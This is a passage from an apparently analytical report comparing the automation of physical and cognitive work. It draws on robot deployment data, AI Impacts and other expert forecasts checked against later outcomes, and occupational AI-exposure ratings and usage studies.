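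Waymo's cars also need much less human help than the cleaning robots. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They give the cars guidance in confusing situations and do not normally steer. Tau had roughly one operator per robot. The comparison leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the taxis, but Waymo would need a very large number of them to match Tau's ratio.

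### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

A care home is somewhere between a factory and a family home. It has trained staff and regular routines, but the work involves touching frail people. Japan's government had spent more than $300 million on developing care robots by 2018, hoping to relieve a shortage of workers. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at one Japanese nursing home try three of them and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

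Hug was a machine for lifting residents out of bed. Care workers stopped using it within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it suited only some residents. Paro, a robotic seal that responds to stroking, was more popular, but one resident tried to pull off its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to watch them. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise classes, but residents followed it only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements.

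All three machines created work for staff, who had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents and put them away. Wright also thought they made the job worse, because workers spent less time with residents and more time tending equipment. This was one home, with machines now roughly a decade old. Newer ones may need less attention, but the work of fetching, supervising and storing a robot doesn't depend much on how clever it is.

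*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), a larger study by the economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston, reached a more favourable conclusion. It followed Japanese nursing homes over time and found that those that adopted robots employed more care workers and kept them more easily. They also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. Well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to treat staff and residents well, so the robots may not account for all of these differences.

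The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert a worker when a resident gets out of bed. These devices collect and pass on information without lifting or holding anyone, which is close to cognitive work, and they save staff a walk down the corridor to check. The Hug robot in Wright's study had to do the physical part of care, and staff abandoned it before the other machines. Neither study found robots replacing care workers.

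### Who buys humanoids

Estimates of humanoid numbers for 2025, the latest full year with figures, vary. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* puts shipments at roughly 13,000, most of them Chinese. Barclays, cited by CBS News, estimates that 15,000 were deployed. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, thinks about 20,000 were installed. A spread this wide isn't surprising, because companies may ship a robot in one year and install it in the next, and analysts differ about what counts as a humanoid. By any of these counts, robot vacuums outsold humanoids by at least a thousand to one.

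The sources disagree more seriously about who bought the robots. Barclays estimates that 90% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 went to industrial settings such as factories and warehouses. Zhou estimates in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) that only a few thousand were working and that customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Both could be partly right if many of the robots in factories were on trial or collecting training data. One Chinese manufacturer, UBTECH, sent more than 1,000 humanoids to factories that year, according to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*, but delivery figures don't show how many hours the robots worked. Both estimates imply that few humanoids were in homes.

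Orders can also be misleading. Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, listed its shares in New York in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Nexithon Technologies found that Agility had earned $174,362 in the first half of the year and sold no robots. Agility had commitments from nine facilities, but customers had confirmed only one deployment, and its flagship customer had three robots. It also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from one related party, with shipping to start in 2027. That is $300,000 a robot, 15 times the price of a NEO, though the contract may include services.

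### What companies don't publish

Customers' and reporters' experiences show that the general-purpose home robots on offer in 2026 rely heavily on people, but not how fast that reliance is shrinking. To measure the change, companies would have to publish how many minutes an operator spends on each hour of robot work, broken down by chore, and how often the robot fails or breaks something. In the opinion piece *What's happening with humanoid domestic robots?*, Wallis (2026) complains that there is little reliable information about home humanoids and advises readers to trust nothing without proof.

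1X leaves open which chores NEO can do alone, most likely because the list is short or still changing. A company could also keep quiet about a good success rate so that competitors can't learn from it, and small firms have little time to compile statistics. But nearly eliminating operators would cut a startup's costs and impress investors, so a startup that had done it would have an obvious reason to announce it.

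A consumer organisation could give buyers better evidence without waiting for the companies. It could buy several robots anonymously, put them in ordinary homes for three months, and record all the time that owners and remote operators spend on them. It would need the manufacturers' cooperation only to measure the operators' time, and it would be worth reporting if a manufacturer refused.

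## Expert forecasts compared with what happened

Moravec's paradox was well known by 2016, yet a large group of AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry before computers could write a good school essay. Their forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers three times. The project recorded what each milestone requires, so the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

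### How the surveys worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, to which 352 of 1,634 invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences responded. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers both later surveys.

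Respondents estimated when AI would reach particular milestones. Each person saw only a few, so some milestones were judged by as few as 24 people in 2016, compared with about 250 for each in 2023. The wording is often demanding; a laundry robot, for example, has to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The later surveys defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year, so a milestone can be feasible before anyone has reached it.

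Researchers received one of two versions of each question. One version asked how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other asked for the chance of success by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The two versions produce different forecasts, although they should produce the same one. In 2023, people who named years forecast an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities forecast an even chance within 34 years. AI Impacts combines both groups' answers, so its published dates are partly a compromise between them.

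To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives the probability *F*(*t*) that the milestone arrives within *t* years. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

group *F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n*

The group's median forecast is the point at which this average reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher sees an 80% chance of a laundry robot within ten years and another sees a 20% chance. The average is 50%, so their joint median forecast is ten years, even though neither researcher's own median is ten years.

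Other ways of combining the answers give different dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters instead of averaging the curves. They give 2059 as the 2016 group's forecast for a bestselling novel by AI, compared with 2049 in the original analysis. A similar group they surveyed in 2019 expected the novel by 2034. A difference of a few years between two milestones therefore means little, but a difference of several decades is harder to dismiss.

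### All tasks and all jobs

AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all jobs | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

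These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job at about the same time. In the later surveys, respondents were told for both questions to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and to exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may explain it. Before people forecast the automation of all jobs, they considered truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers one by one, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon's whole job probably makes automation seem further off than picturing "tasks" does. Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes one of these dates as the experts' view should quote both.

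In 2023, respondents named computing and mathematics most often (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). No manual trade made the top five. These answers are nearly the reverse of what Erdil and Schaal predicted from evolutionary theory, though the respondents were mostly computer scientists and may have thought first of their own work.

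### Nine forecasts from 2016

The table gives the 2016 median forecasts for nine milestones. Nobody has officially ruled on whether these milestones were met, so the verdicts are judgements based on the survey's wording and on what machines have shown they can do.

| Milestone | Forecast, in years from 2016 | Forecast year | When met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Not yet |
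| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 8 | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 8.2 | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | 2027 | Doubtful |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 | Doubtful; probably 2026 |
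| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 2059 | Doubtful; partly by 2026 |

Robots fold laundry too slowly to fulfil the forecast. The best ones fold simple items reliably, but Physical Intelligence's robots took about five times as long as a person even on towels. A well-funded laboratory might close that gap within a year if it tried, which would make the task feasible by AI Impacts' definition. Even then, the forecast would have been several years too early.

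The forecast for LEGO assembly failed more clearly. The task covers "any set", including those with thousands of small pieces, and the robot must work without specialised hardware. Robots can join some bricks, but in February 2026 Rivière and Denain put the assembly of IKEA furniture, which has far fewer and larger parts, on the lowest step of their scale.

In the Python milestone, the system is given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting in progress. OpenAI's Codex could write sorting programs in 2021, but its training data contained many of them, so a strict judge might choose a later date. The essay milestone is easier to date, because ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 were soon writing essays that teachers struggled to tell from good students' work. The date for translation is approximate because the milestone covers most kinds of text in most popular languages,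 and systems improved at different times in different languages.

In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the best human entrant scored 90. That was about 25 years earlier than the researchers had forecast.

Whether the other three milestones have been met is debatable. Since about 2024, anyone has been able to turn a written prompt into a finished song, and AI music has appeared on some specialist sales charts, but whether a song is "good enough to reach" the Top 40 depends on taste and marketing as well as on the music. AI systems have proved results that the best mathematics journals would surely publish, but the milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems, and people have chosen most of the famous problems that AI has solved.

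The running milestone describes a 5 km race through city streets against the fastest human runners. In April 2026, a humanoid built by the phone company Honor reportedly won the robot half marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, and the fastest men need nearly 13. *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026) mentions robots sprinting at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, but a sprint doesn't test speed over 5 km. The half marathon was not the race the milestone describes, but if the April time is right, such a race looks feasible about two years ahead of the forecast.

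### How often the order was wrong

Three of these milestones need a robot and six are cognitive work, which makes 18 pairs of one physical and one cognitive milestone. The 2016 forecasts had the physical milestone coming first in 12 pairs and the cognitive one in six.

Setting aside the song and the journal theorems leaves 12 pairs, and the cognitive milestone came first in all of them. The doubt about running doesn't affect this count, because DeepSeek's Putnam result came five months before the Beijing race. Researchers had forecast the right order in five of the 12 pairs and the opposite order in seven:

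- They expected laundry before translation, Python code, the school essay and the Putnam.
- They expected LEGO before the school essay and the Putnam.
- They expected the 5 km race before the Putnam.

Counting the song and the theorems as met, but not the race, raises the number of reversals to 12 out of 18. Either way, ranking every cognitive milestone first would have been much more accurate than the researchers' forecasts.

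This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only three of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey need a robot, and laundry accounts for four of the seven reversals. Some forecasts were also nearly tied, such as those for LEGO and the school essay, which were little more than a year apart. A change of wording could easily produce a larger gap. But the researchers put laundry 28 years before the Putnam, and wording is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

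Among the physical milestones, running has probably arrived early, while laundry and LEGO, which require handling objects, are both late. The researchers therefore underestimated the difficulty of using hands rather than of physical tasks in general, and they overestimated the difficulty of mathematics.

There is some evidence that this was not due to a shortage of roboticists among the respondents, who came from machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which roboticists expected machines to match people overall by 2065 and other AI experts by 2061. Those dates are too close to suggest that roboticists were much more cautious, although Walsh asked about AI in general rather than household chores.

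### What researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers forecast earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks repeated from 2022. The order they predicted was still a poor guide to what happened. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop employee before AI could find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source program without human help. Less than two years later, in the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found real flaws in widely used open-source software and wrote patches for some of them, while robots still could not fold laundry at a shop employee's speed.

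The survey also asked about a new physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would receive. Researchers expected AI to do this before it could write a machine learning paper good enough for a leading conference, and before it could routinely produce publishable theorems. Nobody has shown a robot wiring a house. AI hasn't clearly met the theorem milestone as worded either, but it is far closer to doing that than to wiring a house.

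The researchers also misjudged the order within cognitive work. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. This was a natural guess when language models wrote fluently but made mistakes in arithmetic. They did not account for how much models would improve by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

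The 2023 survey's hardest mathematical task was to solve one of a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is on that list, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is correct, but it doesn't meet this milestone by itself, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

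The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, had faced an easier version of the question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in August and September 2025, when the panel asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came about 14 months after the survey, satisfies that wording. If the yearly probability were constant, the 60% forecast would imply about a 7% chance of this happening within 14 months.

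A single surprise is weak evidence against forecasters who allowed for it, but LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts from November and December 2025 about a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

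### Seventeen household chores

The AI Impacts surveys cover only one household chore. The most detailed forecast for other household tasks is *The future(s) of unpaid work*, a British and Japanese study of 17 tasks by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023). They asked 65 experts what percentage of the time people spend on each task could be automated within five and ten years, and told them to count any use of AI technology.

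The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers with anonymous explanations, and can then revise their own. All but eight of the 65 experts changed at least one answer. The typical spread of the ten-year estimates narrowed only from about 28 percentage points to 24, so the experts still disagreed considerably.

On average, the experts thought that 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. Their ten-year estimates averaged 44% for housework and 28% for care work, with grocery shopping the highest of the 17 tasks and physical childcare the lowest. The researchers had told the experts to consider only what was technically possible, but many of the experts' explanations for the low care figures concerned privacy, children's development and whether society would accept a machine that looks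 after a child.

The forecasts varied widely between experts. The most pessimistic expert expected 9% of the time to be automatable within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72%. British experts averaged 42% and Japanese experts 36%. In Britain men were more optimistic than women, while in Japan the reverse was true.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that differences in how much housework men and women do may explain this. Working-age men in Japan spend 18% as much time on domestic work as women do, compared with 56% in Britain. Some Japanese men in the study argued that few households would pay for such expensive machines. A Japanese woman on the panel pointed out that people already buy costly vacuum cleaners and rice cookers if they use them every day. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because the groups were small and not randomly selected.

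Experts in corporate laboratories and startups, who were closest to building the technology, gave the lowest estimates. They estimated 35% after ten years, compared with 40% for academics and 42% for people on the business side, such as investors and marketers.

The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so their five-year forecasts can now be checked. An average American couple does 28 hours of housework a week, and 27% of that is about seven and a half hours. A robot vacuum saves them perhaps 40 minutes a week. Epoch AI judged that automation had not got beyond the laboratory by February 2026 for any household task that involves handling objects, so the forecast looks much too high for cooking, tidying and laundry.

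The forecast may look more accurate for chores that are largely cognitive, such as planning and ordering the weekly shop or helping with homework. The 27% figure counts all 17 tasks equally, however long people spend on each, so it can't be compared exactly with hours saved. The ten-year forecasts are for 2030 and 2031. For their average to be right, the usefulness of robots would have to increase much more in the next four or five years than it has in the last five.

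### When robots will do the chores

Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 of when robots will match people at physical work range from immediately to the middle of the century. Three come from executives whose companies sell robots or the chips that run them. Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* quotes the chief executive of Neura Robotics, who expects machines to take over all physical work in two to five years. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in January that humanoids would match human ability within the year. With a few weeks of 2026 left, they are still far from doing so. Elon Musk expects Tesla to be selling its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027.

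Journalists have been somewhat more cautious. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) quotes a prediction that many homes will have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030". The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that the home may be their first destination. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of the magazine's reporting, reports that about 60% of humanoids are used for data collection, research and entertainment. It lists weak components and high prices among the reasons they do little other work.

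Homes might get robots early partly because light use makes durability easier to achieve. According to that summary, Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bends every two seconds would reach that total after about 11,000 hours. It would last about 18 months in a warehouse that runs its robots for 20 hours a day, but ten years in a home that needs three hours of chores a day. However, light use also makes a household robot expensive for each hour it saves.

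Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, is much less hopeful. He predicted in December 2026 that it will be "twenty, thirty years before robots are doing your chores in your house" (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*). Hurst says that simulations can't capture every physical interaction a robot will have, and that insurers and safety regulators will need time to accept robots that touch people. Agility sells to warehouses, so it suits him if customers think robots belong there first. But he also has more reason than most people in the industry to talk up humanoids, and his forecast puts a large market further off than most investors plan for.

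Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gave no date, but said in January that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

Part of this spread comes from people forecasting different things. Households can already buy a humanoid, since 1X takes orders for NEO, and Musk could meet his date with a robot that does very little. Hurst seems to mean robots that ordinary families rely on for housework. A robot that can do three or four chores unsupervised would fall between the two, and hardly anybody has given a date for that.

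The record since 2016 gives some reason to side with the cautious forecasters, because the expected dates for folding laundry and assembling LEGO have passed without success, but it doesn't show that 30 years is right. About three months after Holson estimated that home robots were 15 years away, Physical Intelligence's robots managed many of his test tasks, though not reliably. Roboticists may be too pessimistic about when a robot will first manage a chore but right about how long it will take for robots to do it every day in millions of homes.

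LEAP's questions on science and AI research concern cognitive work, so they are little help here. The forecasting site Metaculus comes closer with *Laborers and Movers*, which collects forecasts of how employment in manual moving work will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. Its professional forecasters disagree about the cause of any change. One expects humanoids to have real effects soon, while Ľuboš Saloky considers them experimental, with high costs and immature perception and dexterity. Yann Riviere points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots.

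The arithmetic supports Riviere. At Barclays' estimate of 15,000 humanoids for 2025, replacing seven million workers would take more than 450 years if each robot replaced one worker. Production will grow, and Morgan Stanley forecasts nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, according to *Media Monitor*. Reaching that number would require output to grow by about 50% a year for 25 years, even if no robot ever wore out. At that pace, the world would have built its first seven million humanoids by around 2038, about one for every 19 American households.

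## Ratings of job exposure compared with actual use

Economists also predict the order of automation by rating each occupation's exposure, meaning how far a technology could perform or speed up its tasks. Researchers can now check these ratings against AI companies' data on observed use, meaning the share of tasks for which usage logs or surveys show people using AI. The best-known rating of 2013 placed the automation of restaurant cooks and dishwashers well before that of writers and mathematicians. The best-known rating of 2023 put writers and mathematicians near the top for exposure and dishwashers near the bottom.

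### How tasks become a score

Most ratings start from the O*NET database and follow the same four steps:

1. Split an occupation into its tasks.
2. Rate each task by the same question, such as whether a machine could halve the time it takes.
3. Give each task a weight that reflects its importance to the job.
4. Multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates how exposed job tasks are to language models. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's main scheme, an occupation's core tasks count twice as much as its supplementary ones.

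Suppose a writer has three core tasks, which are drafting (1), revising (1) and searching archives (0.5), and one supplementary task, giving public readings (0):

(2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 7 = 0.71

A dishwasher's core tasks might be washing dishes, cleaning the kitchen and carrying supplies, all of which score 0, with stock lists (0.5) as a supplementary task:

(2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 7 = 0.07

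These tasks and ratings are invented, but the real scores are similar. Human raters gave writers and authors an exposure score of 0.825. Jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, averaged 0.06.

The weights can produce odd results. Barbers were rated fairly exposed, presumably because the weights understated how much of the job is cutting hair.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

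The practice of dividing jobs into tasks and asking which ones a computer can do draws heavily on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
| --- | --- | --- |
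| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace workers | Legal writing, medical diagnosis, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: computers make little difference |

They expressed the argument as an equation for the economy's output, in which *R* is routine labour, *N* is non-routine labour, *C* is computing and *b* is a number between 0 and 1:

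output = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵇ × *N*ᵇ

Because the equation adds *R* and *C* together, computers can replace routine labour directly. Nothing replaces non-routine labour, *N*, which becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper and firms buy more computing. If *b* is one half and *R* and *N* are both 1, raising *C* from 0 to 3 doubles both output and the amount that a little extra non-routine work would add. Autor and colleagues expected computers neither to replace work such as cleaning and driving nor to help much with it, so they meant the equation to cover mainly the other three boxes of the table.

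They were right that cleaning would be hard to automate. They drew their explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and the robotics company Physical Intelligence says much the same about scrubbing a greasy pan. But they applied the same reasoning to legal writing and medical diagnosis, where language models have since become useful, and to driving in city traffic, which Waymo's taxis now do.

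The framework failed in these cases because machine learning finds patterns in examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Autor and colleagues knew that such software was under development, but it had played little part in the computer revolution they were studying. Once machines could learn this way, the supply of examples mattered more, which favoured automating legal writing over pan scrubbing.

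### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

Ten years later, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to update the theory in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They argued that with enough data, computers could already do almost any task that avoided three bottlenecks: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and "perception and manipulation", the difficulty of recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. They pointed out that most homes are unstructured, and thought that the problems of perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two.

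They did not rate individual tasks. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each 1 if machines could do the whole job and 0 if not, choosing only occupations they felt sure about. They then took nine O*NET measures that correspond to the bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped or awkward spaces.
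- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

A statistical program called a classifier learned how the 70 labels varied with these nine measures. It gave every occupation a number *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those with a label of 1, and converted it into a probability:

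probability of automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

When *f* is zero, the probability is 50%. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations and counted those with a probability of 70% or more as high risk. About 65 million people, or 47% of American workers, worked in these occupations.

| Occupation | Researchers' label | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant cooks | None | 0.96 |
| Dishwashers | Automatable | 0.77 |
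| Maids and housekeepers | Not automatable | 0.69 |
| Computer programmers | None | 0.48 |
| Cooks in private households | None | 0.30 |
| Mathematicians | None | 0.047 |
| Developers of software applications | None | 0.042 |
| Writers and authors | None | 0.038 |

The table has four physical and four cognitive occupations. In 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one physical and one cognitive job, the physical job has the higher probability. The only exception is that programmers score higher than cooks in private households. By 2026 AI systems had advanced much further in software and mathematics than robots had in cooking.

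The probabilities are for automating an entire job over "perhaps a decade or two", and nobody has fully automated the work of writers or mathematicians. But Frey and Osborne also said that the scores could serve as a rough timeline, so it is fair to check their order. The ranking looks better for data entry clerks (0.99), paralegals (0.94), taxi drivers (0.89) and proofreaders (0.84). All scored high, and machines can now do much of their work. The ranking was wrong mainly about creative cognitive work and manual service jobs.

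The manual jobs scored surprisingly high, given that the researchers had named manipulation as a bottleneck. One reason is that O*NET rates dexterity by how demanding a task is for people. Its examples are screwing in a light bulb for a low level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible for a medium level, and open-heart surgery for a high level. Making a bed takes dexterity that almost every adult has, so a scale like this gives it little weight however hard it is for a robot, which builds Moravec's paradox into the data.

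Occupations in the high-risk group needed more manual dexterity on average than those in the low-risk group (36 against 22), but much less originality (32 against 51). The scores mostly followed creativity and social skill, the abilities that distinguish one worker from another, and the manipulation bottleneck did little to lower the scores of manual jobs.

The researchers had labelled housekeepers as not automatable, but the classifier allowed for errors in the labels and adjusted those that didn't fit the general pattern, which put housekeepers just below the high-risk line. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that waiters were also labelled not automatable but were given a 94% probability of automation. It adds that choosing occupations on which everybody agrees doesn't remove bias, because the whole group can be wrong in the same way.

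Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and seeing how well it predicted the labels of the rest. It scored almost 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine measures, but it can't show that they were correct.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) anticipated automated programming better in its text than in its estimates. It said that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs from a description, but it gave application developers a 4% probability of automation.

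### Separating robots from AI

Frey and Osborne's single score covers robots and software together, so it can't show which of them threatens a job. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, scored AI, robots and ordinary software separately by measuring how much the text of patents for each overlaps with the text of job descriptions. If many AI patents describe diagnosing disease, for example, occupations whose tasks include diagnosis get a high score for AI. Brookings, a think tank that has used the method, considers it useful because researchers had seen too little of AI in use to judge its effects directly.

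Low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage jobs to AI. These findings came three years before ChatGPT, and the one about AI has held up well. The robot finding is harder to use as a forecast. A patent shows that somebody is trying to automate a task, but the invention may be unreliable, such as a gripper that drops one plate in ten. Occupations are also ranked from 1 to 100 separately for each technology, so a cleaner scoring 80 for robots and an accountant scoring 80 for AI wouldn't mean that machines would do both jobs equally soon.

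The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues leave robots out completely, because the question is only how much time a language model could save. Their results depend heavily on how much credit the software built around a model receives:

- **Model alone:** about 15% of all tasks would take half the time or less.
- **Model with additional software:** the share rises to between 47% and 56%.

"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models and 19% had at least half, counting tasks that need extra software at half weight. Interpreters, writers and mathematicians were among the most exposed. No worker in the group that includes dishwashers had an occupation with more than half its tasks exposed. Jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship, such as many skilled trades, had an average exposure score of only 0.04 out of 1.

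These ratings tend to be lower for occupations with higher robot scores. With several other ratings and wages held constant, an occupation 50 points higher on Webb's robot scale scored about 0.19 lower for language models. The low scores for manual work were predictable, since a program that produces text can't carry plates, and Eloundou and colleagues themselves rated the activities that clearly required physical effort or dexterity. The scores indicate which jobs consist of text and information, but they provide no evidence on how soon a robot could wash dishes.

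For cognitive work, the ratings depend on who does the rating. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI, so they knew the models well but not most of the jobs. GPT-4 also rated the tasks. When judging whether a model alone could halve the time a task takes, people and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks. But each answered yes for only about 15% of tasks, so two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement was much better for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

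Some errors in the exposure ratings come from broad O*NET categories. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails a receipt. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) calls the ratings an empirical foundation of the debate about the future of work, so errors in them affect a good deal of later research.

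### What people use AI for

In March 2026 Anthropic compared the ratings with the Anthropic Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude. It calculated each occupation's "observed exposure" by counting the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task counted in full if Claude did it automatically and half if people worked on it together with Claude. Anthropic then weighted each task by the share of working time it takes.

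The gap was large even in computer and mathematical occupations, where AI is strongest. By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of tasks in these occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. Part of the difference arises because collaborative use counts at half weight. If all the recorded use were collaborative, 33% would mean that people used Claude for tasks that fill 66% of their working time. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks reached 67%.

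At the other end, 30% of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure. Anthropic's examples include cooks, dishwashers, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. The method largely guarantees this result, because a task with a theoretical rating of 0 can't count as covered, however often people ask Claude about it.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, used a method that lets manual jobs score above zero. It analysed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model compared each conversation with 332 general work activities and recorded separately what the user was trying to do and what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to repair a tap, the user's goal is to repair it and the chatbot's action is to explain how.

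An activity adds to an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the recorded activity. Its contribution is then the product of three numbers, which are its weight in the job, the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and the share in which Copilot could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose an activity is 30% of a job, Copilot completes it 80% of the time, and half of the conversations pass the last test:

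0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12

Even a job made up entirely of such activities would score only 0.4. The scores are therefore useful for comparing occupations but do not give the share of a job that AI can do.

| Occupation group | Score | Similar unpaid chore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 | None |
| Mathematical scientists | 0.32 | None |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 | None |
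| Cooks and food preparation workers | 0.15 | Cooking |
| Building cleaners and pest controllers | 0.08 | Cleaning |
| Textile, clothing and laundry workers | 0.05 | Laundry |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 | Caring for a relative |
| Grounds maintenance workers | 0.04 | Gardening |

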